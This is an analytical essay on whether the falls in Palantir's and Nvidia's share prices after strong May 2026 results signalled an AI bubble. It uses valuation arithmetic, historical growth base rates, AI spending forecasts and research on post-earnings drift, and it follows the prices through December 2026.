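Both rates come from Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University who publishes his valuations of well-known companies. In *Trillion Dollar Market Caps*, he estimated in late 2025 that investors required an annual return of about 8% from American shares overall and 9% to 12% from riskier ones. He expected the economy to grow by about 4% a year in the long run, including inflation.

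The formula divides by a small difference between two uncertain numbers, so tiny changes in either have large effects. If the gap between the rates widens from 4.00 to 4.07 percentage points, the value drops from $100 to $98.28, or 1.7%. A gap of 4.30 points gives $93.02, a drop of 7%. Nvidia's and Palantir's shares fell by almost exactly these percentages, respectively. Nobody can forecast growth over several decades to within 0.3 percentage points, let alone 0.07, so investors could have caused either fall by revising their growth forecasts by less than the margin of error.

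The formula works only for a mature company, because the growth rate has to stay below the discount rate and no company can outgrow the economy for ever. Palantir's current growth of 85% would produce a negative value. Growth also requires reinvestment, which is already subtracted from the cash flow in the formula. A company that earns 10% on its shareholders' capital has to reinvest 40% of its profit to grow by 4% a year, while Nvidia, which averaged 64% over five years, would have to reinvest only 6%.

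A model of Nvidia on the website Stock Analysis on Net does not apply these limits. It assumes that after five years Nvidia's cash flow grows by 25.6% a year for ever, and it uses a discount rate of 27.9%. The resulting value is $348.92 a share, compared with a market price of $223.47, and about 92% of it comes from the permanent growth. At that growth rate, Nvidia's yearly cash flow would exceed the present output of the world economy, roughly $120 trillion, within another 25 years. Lowering the permanent growth rate by one percentage point would cut the estimate to about $248.

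### Working backwards from the May prices

A safer method treats the fast growth as temporary. It assumes that an investor who bought just before each fall wants a return of 10% a year for ten years, and that the company will then be worth 25 times its yearly free cash flow. It also assumes no dividends and a constant number of shares, so the whole return must come from a higher market value.

| | Palantir, 4 May | Nvidia, 20 May |
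|---|---|---|
| Market value | $350.5 billion | $5,412 billion |
| Market value after ten years at 10% a year | $909 billion | $14,038 billion |
| Free cash flow needed (one twenty-fifth of that) | $36.4 billion | $562 billion |
| Free cash flow as a share of revenue | 45% | 50% |
| Revenue needed in year ten | $81 billion | $1,123 billion |
| Starting revenue | $7.66 billion (2026 guidance) | $326 billion (latest quarter × 4) |
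| Growth needed | 27% a year | 13% a year |

The starting figures slightly understate the growth both companies needed, because they include growth that had not happened yet or had lasted only one quarter. If we start from the last twelve months' revenue, Palantir would need to grow 31% a year and Nvidia 16%.

The cash margins used in the calculation are close to what the companies earn now. *Palantir Q1 2026 Earnings* (Estrada, 2026) reports adjusted free cash flow of 57% of revenue for the quarter. Paying staff in shares uses no cash, but it creates new shares. Because the calculation assumes no new shares, it counts that pay as if it were cash, which lowers the margin by 12 percentage points to 45%. Nvidia's free cash flow was 59% of revenue, or about 43% without the boost from the timing of tax and customer payments, so 50% is a middle estimate.

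The multiple of 25 is roughly what the constant-growth formula gives if investors in ten years' time require an 8% return and expect 4% growth. The multiple would be about 17 if they still require 10%, and about 35 if they require 7%. The next table shows the growth needed when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Assumption changed | Palantir | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 13% |
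| Investors want 8% a year for the ten years | 24% | 11% |
| Investors want 12% a year | 29% | 15% |
| Final value 35 times free cash flow | 22% | 9% |
| Final value 17 times free cash flow | 32% | 18% |
| Cash margin 10 points higher | 24% | 11% |
| Cash margin 10 points lower | 30% | 16% |
| All three changes that help | 18% | 5% |
| All three changes that hurt | 37% | 22% |

The last two rows matter most for the argument about a bubble. The growth Nvidia needs ranges from barely faster than the economy under favourable assumptions to more than 20% a year for a decade under harsh ones, and the arithmetic is correct in both cases. The final multiple makes the biggest difference and is the hardest assumption to defend, because it is a guess about what investors will pay in 2036.

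The assumption about dividends is wrong for Nvidia, which reported returning about $20 billion to shareholders in the quarter through buybacks and dividends. At that pace, shareholders receive about 1.5% of the market value a year, so the rest of their return has to be only 8.5%, and the growth needed drops from 13% to about 12%.

The share price falls in May barely changed the growth required. Palantir's closing price on 5 May required growth of 25.7% a year, down from 26.6%. The growth required for Nvidia fell by 0.2 percentage points.

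### How often companies have grown this fast

The best available check is the record of companies of similar size. *The Base Rate Book* (Mauboussin, Callahan and Majd, 2016), written for the bank Credit Suisse, collects the sales growth of the world's 1,000 most valuable companies in each year from 1950 to 2015. Its growth rates exclude inflation. Assuming inflation of 2.5%, Palantir's 27% becomes about 23.5% and Nvidia's 13% becomes about 10.4%.

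The size groups are in 2015 dollars. Prices have risen by roughly 40% since then, so Palantir's 2026 revenue is about $5.5 billion in those dollars, and Nvidia's is far above $50 billion.

| | Palantir | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group, by sales at the start | $4.5 to $7 billion | over $50 billion |
| Ten-year periods in the group | 3,898 | 1,099 |
| Growth needed, after inflation | 23.5% a year | 10.4% a year |
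| Periods that came close | 59 with at least 20% (1.5%) | 43 with at least 10% (3.9%) |
| Periods well above | 26 with at least 25% (0.7%) | 10 with at least 15% (0.9%) |

About 1% of companies of Palantir's size have grown as fast as its share price required, and about 4% of companies of Nvidia's size have grown as fast as Nvidia's required. These figures overstate the chances because they leave out companies that did not last the ten years, and about half of all public companies disappear within ten years of listing, mostly through mergers. Nvidia's figure is also too high because growth slows with size, and its revenue is several times the $50 billion minimum for its size group.

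The Decoder reports a more recent count by the research group Epoch AI, which found that only seven American companies in the past fifty years had grown from $10 billion to $100 billion in sales within ten years. Tesla and Meta were the fastest, at seven years. Palantir would have to multiply its sales by a similar factor, from $7.66 billion to $81 billion.

One objection to relying on these tables is that neither company is typical. Nvidia's revenue grew by an average of more than 110% a year in the three years to April 2026. Among companies that started with $12 billion to $25 billion of sales, fewer than one in 200 had managed even 45% a year over three years. A forecaster who relied on the tables in 2023 would have badly underestimated Nvidia's growth.

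But past growth is a poor guide to future growth. Mauboussin and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.30 between one year's sales growth and the next, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Over periods of three or five years, the correlation was below 0.2. They recommend starting from the typical growth rate and looking for reasons to depart from it. They use Tesla as an example. In 2015 its chief executive, Elon Musk, hoped to increase sales by 50% a year for ten years, from about $6 billion. No company in the group had done that, and Tesla also fell far short, although it grew faster than almost any company of its size.

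There is a strong reason to expect Palantir to depart from the average, because much of the growth is near-term. If its revenue grew by 45% a year from 2025 to 2030, it would reach about $29 billion, and 19% a year over the following six years would then take it to $81 billion. Growth of 27% a year for a decade sounds less plausible than a fast start followed by a slowdown, although both reach the same revenue. The slowdown in Palantir's contracts matters because losing even one of the fast years would raise the growth required in the later ones.

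### What customers would have to spend

The $1.1 trillion a year Nvidia would need to collect is a very large amount for one supplier, even though its required growth looks easier as a percentage. Its customers could keep paying that much only if they earned far more from AI than they do now.

Damodaran estimated in slides from 2025 that a $500 billion AI chip market would need $2.5 trillion to $3 trillion in sales of AI products and services, or $5 to $6 for each dollar spent on chips. At that ratio, $1.1 trillion of Nvidia revenue would need $5.6 trillion to $6.7 trillion of AI sales a year, about 5% of current world output. The total would have to be higher if rival chipmakers kept a share of the market.

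Current forecasts for AI developers are far below that, though they cover earlier years. In February Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI expected more than $280 billion of revenue in 2030, up from an annual rate of just over $20 billion in 2025. If Nvidia's revenue grew steadily by 13% a year, it would reach about $535 billion in 2030, which at the same ratio would require around $3 trillion of AI sales. OpenAI would supply roughly a tenth of those sales if it met its own very ambitious forecast.

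The ratio is the weak point in this calculation, because some chip buyers never sell AI as a product. Meta can earn back the cost of chips through better-targeted advertising, and other companies can do so by cutting costs. In his slides, Damodaran also forecast that the AI chip market would grow from $80 billion in 2024 to $500 billion in 2034. Nvidia's data-centre computing revenue was already running at $242 billion a year in the quarter to April 2026, almost half the 2034 forecast.

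AI developers' sales have also grown faster than sceptics expected. According to Epoch AI, the industry's revenue was tripling or quadrupling each year, and growth sped up in 2026, even though one would expect it to slow as companies get larger. Nvidia expects the world to spend $3 trillion to $4 trillion a year on AI infrastructure by 2030, according to Morningstar's *Nvidia Stock Now Looks Like a Bargain*. If a third of that went to Nvidia, its revenue would reach about $1.1 trillion six years earlier than its share price required. But Nvidia would benefit from such spending, and its forecast does not show who would pay for it.

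Damodaran is less confident. In September he told Erlichman (2026), in *Wall Street’s ‘dean of valuation’ grades 9 trillion-dollar stocks*, that companies had invested about $2.5 trillion in AI without anyone knowing what customers would pay for the result. He also argues that the prices of AI companies may make sense individually but not together, because investors in each company assume it will win a large part of the same new market, and those parts add up to more than the whole market. He calls this the big market delusion. It applies to Palantir as well as Nvidia, because the prices of Palantir, OpenAI and Anthropic partly depend on the same business customers.

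Weak sales of AI might not affect Nvidia for some time, because it gets paid when data centres are built, while their owners take years to earn the money back. Damodaran (2026) argues in *The AI Trade Deconstructed* that the interests of suppliers and builders will diverge from now on. Nvidia's chip sales could therefore stay strong for a few years even if sales of AI itself disappoint, but it is hard to imagine that lasting ten years.

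### What professional valuations assumed

Morningstar estimated that a Palantir share was worth $153, 5% above the price before the fall. Its *Ahead of earnings, is Nvidia a buy, a sell, or fairly valued?* (2026) valued an Nvidia share at $260 before the May report. The firm raised that estimate to $280 after the report, 25% above the price on 20 May. By these estimates, both shares were reasonably priced or cheap even before they fell.

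The estimate for Palantir assumes that revenue will grow by an average of 45% a year for five years. In Mauboussin and colleagues' data, companies roughly the size of Palantir in 2025 ($3 billion to $4.5 billion of sales in 2015 dollars) grew by at least 40% a year after inflation in only 20 of 4,599 five-year periods. Business students at the University of Iowa assumed similar growth of 45% to 50% through 2031 in *Palantir Technologies Inc* (2026), and described the assumption as extremely optimistic.

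Morningstar rates the uncertainty of its figure "very high", mostly because of the size of the market that Palantir's software could serve. It expects that market to reach $1.4 trillion by 2033. Morningstar thinks the shares would be worth about $300 if the market exceeded $1.6 trillion and Palantir won nearly 3% of it, just under $48 billion. They would be worth far less than $153 if the market stayed small or a real alternative to Palantir appeared. Morningstar also assumes 12% growth after the tenth year, which is above any ordinary discount rate, so that growth too would eventually have to slow.

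For Nvidia, Morningstar expected revenue to grow by 80% in the fiscal year to January 2027, to about $389 billion, and more slowly after that. Its $280 valuation is 30 times that year's expected profit and 20 times the next year's, so it expected profit to rise by another 50% in the second year. It also expected Nvidia's operating margin to stay between the high 50s and mid-60s per cent for ten years. After tax, that is about 48% to 54% of revenue, close to the 50% in the calculation above. The margin assumption would fail first if customers' own chips forced Nvidia to cut its prices.

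Damodaran's most recent break-even figure for Nvidia dates from late 2025, when the company was worth $4.3 trillion. He calculated that it needed about $590 billion of revenue by 2030, or growth of 26% a year, to justify that value. He considered this possible and plausible but not probable, because competition would put pressure on both growth and margins. Scaled up to a value of $5.4 trillion, his method requires about $740 billion of revenue within five years, or growth of 18% a year from Nvidia's latest quarterly rate. This is higher than the 13% above because he assumes growth drops to 4% after five years instead of ten. Damodaran bought Nvidia shares in 2018 and had sold them by February 2026, according to The Master Investor Podcast's *Aswath Damodaran* (2026). In November, discussing Nvidia's change of chief executive in *The Cost of Human Frailty* (Damodaran, 2026), he repeated his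 rule that news can affect a company's value only through its cash flows or its risk.

Some published price targets depend mainly on an unstated assumption that investors will pay a very high multiple of profit. Estrada, writing for the stock-analysis company TIKR, put Palantir at about $496 a share by the end of 2030, with revenue growing by only 25% a year and a net profit margin of 48%. Starting from the 2026 guidance, that growth and margin would produce about $9 billion of profit in 2030. A price of $496 a share would value the company at more than 130 times that profit. At 25 times, the shares would be worth about $94, well below their price in May 2026.

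## Did the May falls predict what came next?

If the falls in May 2026 had been the start of a correction, both companies' shares should have kept falling. Nvidia's eventually did, dropping to about $139 by 4 December, 37% below their close after the May fall. Palantir's fell almost four times as far as Nvidia's in May, but had gained 14% by 5 November.

Nvidia and Palantir shares are so volatile that they will drop steeply at some point after almost any date. A fall on good results is therefore a useful warning only if a steep drop is more likely after it than at other times. The two companies' other reports allow a small test of this, and research on thousands of companies allows a much better one.

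### Twelve reports and eight falls

Palantir and Nvidia published twelve quarterly reports between August 2025 and November 2026. Revenue beat forecasts every time, and the shares fell after eight of the twelve.

| Report | Revenue | Beat | Next-day move | Market-adjusted move (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, August 2025 | $46.7 billion | 1.5% | −0.8% | −1.1 |
| Nvidia, November 2025 | $57.0 billion | 4.1% | −3.2% | −1.6 |
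| Nvidia, February 2026 | $68.1 billion | 2.9% | −5.5% | −4.9 |
| Nvidia, May 2026 | $81.6 billion | 3.4% | −1.8% | −1.9 |
| Nvidia, August 2026 | $96.2 billion | 5.7% | +6.8% | +6.1 |
| Nvidia, November 2026 | $115.8 billion | 6% | −2.9% | −2.7 |
| Palantir, August 2025 | $1.00 billion | 7% | +7.8% | +8.3 |
| Palantir, November 2025 | $1.18 billion | 8% | −7.9% | −6.8 |
| Palantir, February 2026 | $1.41 billion | 6% | +6.8% | +7.7 |
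| Palantir, May 2026 | $1.63 billion | 6% | −6.9% | −7.7 |
| Palantir, August 2026 | about $1.94 billion | 8% | +29.5% | +27.7 |
| Palantir, November 2026 | $2.31 billion | 7% | about −7% | |

FN2's *Palantir Technologies Inc. earnings overview* lists most of Palantir's moves. Palantir's August revenue is calculated from the 93% growth given in Associated Press' *U.S. stock market rallies to records as oil prices ease* (2026), and its November results come from Frazer's *Why Palantir shares fell* (2026). Nvidia's last two revenue figures come from Nvidia (2026) and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as Nvidia's post-earnings rally fizzles* (2026). For August 2026, the beat is measured against the midpoint of each company's guidance instead of the consensus. Palantir's last move is based on an intraday price from 3 November, not a close, so it has no market-adjusted figure.

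The size of the beat was a poor guide to whether the shares would rise or fall. Palantir's revenue was 6% to 8% above forecast every time, but the share reaction ranged from a fall of 8% to a rise of almost 30%. Nvidia's two largest beats came in August and November 2026, and its shares rose after one and fell after the other.

In its August report, Nvidia forecast sales growth of 70% for the next fiscal year, according to Insider Monkey's *Nvidia's (NVDA) Earnings Shock Reignites Faith In The AI Boom*. It had given no such forecast in May, and it usually gives guidance for only one quarter. The shares gained 6.8%, or about $295.7 billion, three times what they had lost on 21 May. The gain fits the view that investors in May had wanted evidence about 2027 and 2028. It fits less well with the idea that strong results had become routine, since it exceeded the 5.4% move that options had implied.

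Palantir's revenue growth rose after May, from 85% to 93% and then to 96%, despite fears that it was about to slow. Revenue from American businesses grew 148% in the third quarter, to $984 million. These results don't rule out a later slowdown, because Palantir signs contracts before it records the revenue from them. When the shares fell again in November, MarketWatch's *Here's why Palantir's stock is down despite a 'bombastic' quarter* (2026) pointed to slower growth in American commercial contracts and quoted a fund executive who thought the shares had been "priced to perfection". Commentators had given both explanations in May.

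### What followed each fall

A simple test of the warning is how much an investor would have gained or lost by holding the shares from the close after each fall until the next report. By November, six of the falls had been followed by another report.

| Fall after results | Close after the fall | Price before the next report | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, August 2025 | $180.17 | $186.52 | +4% |
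| Nvidia, November 2025 | $180.64 | $195.56 | +8% |
| Nvidia, February 2026 | $184.89 | $223.47 | +21% |
| Nvidia, May 2026 | $219.51 | about $180 | −18% |
| Palantir, November 2025 | $190.74 | $147.76 | −23% |
| Palantir, May 2026 | $135.91 | about $123 | −9% |

Three rises and three falls is the split we would expect from chance. An investor who took Nvidia's largest fall, in February, as a warning and sold would have missed its largest gain, 21%. Both May falls did come before further losses, which is the best evidence in these figures that such falls predict losses. But Palantir's shares rose 29.5% the day after its next report, which erased its loss.

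Two of the prices are estimates. Nvidia's $180 is calculated from the size of its gain on 27 August, and Palantir's $123 is its approximate price at the end of July, one trading day before it reported results.

### Why November was a poor test for Nvidia

Investors were reacting to more than Nvidia's results when its shares fell 2.9% the day after its 17 November report, although the episode looks like a repeat of May on a larger scale. Revenue had doubled to $115.8 billion, and the company forecast $130 billion for the next quarter, when analysts expected about $125 billion.

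Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before the results call, and the US government was investigating whether restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. The shares were already down 17% since the start of that week, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall for 4th straight day as AI sell-off deepens* (2026). Nvidia's chairman opened the call by saying that the board did not intend to bring Huang back. The shares rose 5.2% in late trading that evening, according to the Straits Times' *Nvidia chairman says board does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026). The next day they rose 2.7% and then lost the whole gain, according to Choe's *S&P 500 losing streak hits five days* (2026).

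No calculation can separate the response to the revenue from the response to the chairman's announcement. But 樊 reports that AMD rose 5.3% and Broadcom 3.6% on the day Nvidia fell to its lowest close since June 2025. The cause was therefore probably specific to Nvidia.

Nvidia's shares also fell after Huang's return. Nvidia announced that the board had reinstated him on 23 November, while the board's own investigation and the government's inquiries continued. Two days later the shares were down 8.7% during trading, in a wider fall that Reuters' *Nasdaq sinks about 4%* (2026) linked to AI spending, new tariffs and the prospect of higher interest rates. On 2 December they lost more than 3% after members of Congress said Huang's explanations had not convinced them. A portfolio manager quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026) thought the market was "struggling to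 price the importance of congressional anger".

The change of leadership cannot explain the whole decline either, because Nvidia shares fell about 10% on 5 November, before Huang resigned (Moneycontrol, 2026, in Hindi).

### AI shares from May to December

The first big move after the May falls was upwards. On 26 May, two trading days after Nvidia's fall, the memory-chip maker Micron rose 19.3% and passed $1 trillion in market value. *S&P 500 sets all-time high* (Choe, 2026) attributes the jump to UBS analysts tripling their price target because they expected demand for memory to stay strong. Micron gained roughly $160 billion that day, more than Palantir and Nvidia together had lost on the days they fell.

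Nvidia fell 6% on Friday 5 June, losing nearly $330 billion in market value, over three times its loss on 21 May. The trigger was a forecast from Broadcom, which helps large customers design their own AI chips. It expected $16 billion of AI chip sales in its next quarter, 7% below the $17.2 billion analysts expected. A strong jobs report had also raised fears of higher interest rates, according to TechRadar's *A knee-jerk reaction or something more?* (2026). The June fall supports the argument that high expectations made AI shares fragile, but it followed a weak forecast, whereas the May falls followed strong ones.

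The two companies' shares diverged over the summer. The next table compares their prices with their closes after the May falls. The data come from *Palantir Technologies (PLTR)*, a price history from which the month-end figures can be calculated; *Nvidia (NVDA) in 2026*; Trading Economics' *Nvidia Stock Price Hits 24-week High* (2026); and MarketBeat.

| | Palantir, against $135.91 | Nvidia, against $219.51 |
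|---|---|---|
| End of May | about $157 (+15%) | $211.14 (−4%) |
| Late June | about $117 (−14%) | $199.32 (−9%) |
| End of July | about $123 (−9%) | $195.04 (−11%) |
| Late August, before Nvidia's report | $179.94 (+32%) | about $180 (−18%) |
| Early November | $155.26 (+14%) | about $206 (−6%) |

The warning about Palantir gave no date, so whether it looked right depended on when someone checked. It looked wrong at the end of May, right in June and July, and wrong again in August. In mid-October the shares reached a record high of $212.94 (*Palantir-Aktie -7%*, 2026), 57% above their May close.

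The wider market also rose, and the S&P 500 set a record on 4 August, helped by company profits that were on course to grow by nearly 50% from a year earlier. A fund manager quoted by Associated Press thought shares looked less expensive than before, because profits had risen while share prices had barely changed in two months.

The autumn was much worse. On 5 November the S&P 500 fell 4.4%. KIRO 7's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) cites worries about the cost of AI infrastructure and about regulation after the midterm elections. Palantir fell almost 7% that day, to the $155.26 in the table, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palantir (PLTR) Drops Nearly 7%, Erasing About $25 Billion in a Day* (2026). By 20 November Nvidia had lost more than $900 billion in seven trading sessions, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia's revenue doubled to $116 billion and shares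 still fell 2.9%* (2026). AI shares then partly recovered, but on 27 November the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were still heading for their worst November since 2008, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026).

A second wave of selling came on 4 December. Nvidia fell 7.8% after a report that it would miss the deadline for its quarterly filing. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) also reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stalled at about $50 billion, nearly 20% below its target for the quarter. Nvidia traded at $139.08 that afternoon (Ivanov, 2026, *Nasdaq 100 falls 2.2% as Nvidia drops 7.6% on AI profit doubts*), and Xinhua's figure of 7.8% implies a slightly lower close. Palantir's price of $155.26 dates from a month earlier, before most of the November selling, so its 14% gain may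 not have lasted into December.

### Was Nvidia's decline what the warning meant?

Nvidia's market value had shrunk by nearly $2 trillion since 21 May, about twenty times the loss on that day. Its shares were 41% below their 14 May high. Greenwood and colleagues counted a 40% fall as a crash, although they applied that threshold to whole industries. Anyone who sold Nvidia in May because the price looked too high avoided a large loss.

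Some of the reasons investors gave for selling were ones that people who believed in a bubble had already given. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) describes a concern that AI may not produce enough profit and productivity to justify the money spent on chips and data centres. The news about OpenAI's revenue is directly relevant to that concern.

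Other causes arose after May. Nobody selling in May knew that Huang would resign. The yield on ten-year US government bonds also rose, from 4.56% on 22 May to 5.02% on 4 December. Adding that difference to the discount rate in the constant-growth example lowers the value of the $100 share by about 10%. The S&P 500 was nevertheless only 2% below its 21 May level, so a warning to Wall Street as a whole had not come true by then.

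Nvidia's valuation ratios fell even faster than its share price because its sales kept growing. At about $139 a share, the company was worth 9 times its last twelve months' revenue, down from 21 times before the May fall, and 13 times its latest adjusted profit at a yearly rate, down from 29. Under the same assumptions about returns and margins, Nvidia had to grow about 4% a year to justify the December price, compared with 13% in May. Either investors had become too pessimistic or they no longer expected Nvidia's current revenue to last.

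This supports the argument that the May price was too high more than the argument that the fall on 21 May was a signal. Palantir's shares fell more than Nvidia's on good results in May but did much better from then to early November, so the larger fall was not a stronger warning in this case.

### What a fall on good news has predicted on average

After a company reports, its share price has historically kept moving in the direction of the news for weeks, an effect called post-earnings-announcement drift. Ball and Brown noticed it in a 1968 study. Victor Bernard and Jacob Thomas measured it in *Post-Earnings-Announcement Drift* (1989), using almost 85,000 quarterly reports from 1974 to 1986. They ranked companies by how far profit differed from a forecast based on the company's own past profits, relative to how erratic those profits usually were. Over the next 60 trading days, shares in the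 top tenth returned 4.2 percentage points more than shares in the bottom tenth, after an adjustment for company size.

Investors may be slow to work out what one quarter's profit implies for the next. Bernard and Thomas favoured this explanation over the alternative, that the extra return compensates investors for some risk. Palantir and Nvidia both reported excellent profits in May, so on this evidence their shares should have drifted up.

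The fall in the share price, by contrast, suggests weaker returns afterwards. *Earnings Announcements Are Full of Surprises* (2008), by Michael Brandt, Runeet Kishore, Pedro Santa-Clara and Mohan Venkatachalam, ranked companies by how their shares moved in the three days around a report. The shares that had risen most later beat those that had fallen most by about 7.5% over a year. This effect was largely separate from the effect of the profits themselves, and an investor who used both earned more than with either alone. When profits are good but the price falls, the two effects should roughly cancel out on average.

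Both effects may matter little for companies this large. Tarun Chordia and colleagues found in *Liquidity and the Post-Earnings-Announcement Drift* (2009) that the drift occurred mainly in shares that are hard to trade, where transaction costs would have used up most of the profit from trading on it. Charles Martineau's *Rest in Peace Post-Earnings Announcement Drift* (2022) finds no drift in large American companies' shares since 2006. Their prices now reflect a profit surprise on the day it is announced.

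Vitaly Meursault and colleagues found one exception in *PEAD.txt* (2023). When they used the text of companies' results calls instead of the profit figure, the drift was still considerable in recent years. Investors may therefore absorb what managers tell them more slowly than they absorb a number. Some delayed reaction to the details of Palantir's or Nvidia's report is possible, but the finding gives no reason to expect a fall every time results beat forecasts but disappoint investors.

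### How little two companies can show

Palantir's shares are too volatile for a few quarters of data to reveal a drift. Their annualised volatility was about 60% in the year to August 2026, which means a typical swing of roughly 30% over three months (60% × √¼). Averaging over many falls reduces this noise, but only with the square root of their number, so telling a drift of 2 percentage points from chance would take about 900 falls ((2 × 30 ÷ 2)² = 900). Palantir's shares fell after three of six reports, or about twice a year, so collecting 900 falls would take 450 years. Detecting a drift of 10 points would still take 36 falls, or 18 years.

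Including Nvidia adds less evidence than it seems to, because the two companies' shares often respond to the same news about AI. When both fall heavily on the same day, as they did on 5 November, the two falls provide less evidence than two independent observations would.

Later prices are also weak evidence about whether the May prices were reasonable. Suppose a share has an equal chance of being worth $200 or $72 in six months. Ignoring interest, $136 is a fair price today, but in six months it will look far too low or far too high. So Nvidia's fall to $139 does not prove that its May price was unreasonable. Nor does Palantir's record high in October prove that $136 was a reasonable price in May, because an overpriced share can become more overpriced, as computer hardware shares did in 1999.

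Quarterly revenue grew by 42% at both Palantir and Nvidia between their May and November reports. To justify the May share prices, revenue had to grow for ten years by roughly 27% a year at Palantir and 13% a year at Nvidia. Both companies were well ahead of that pace, with more than nine years still to go.
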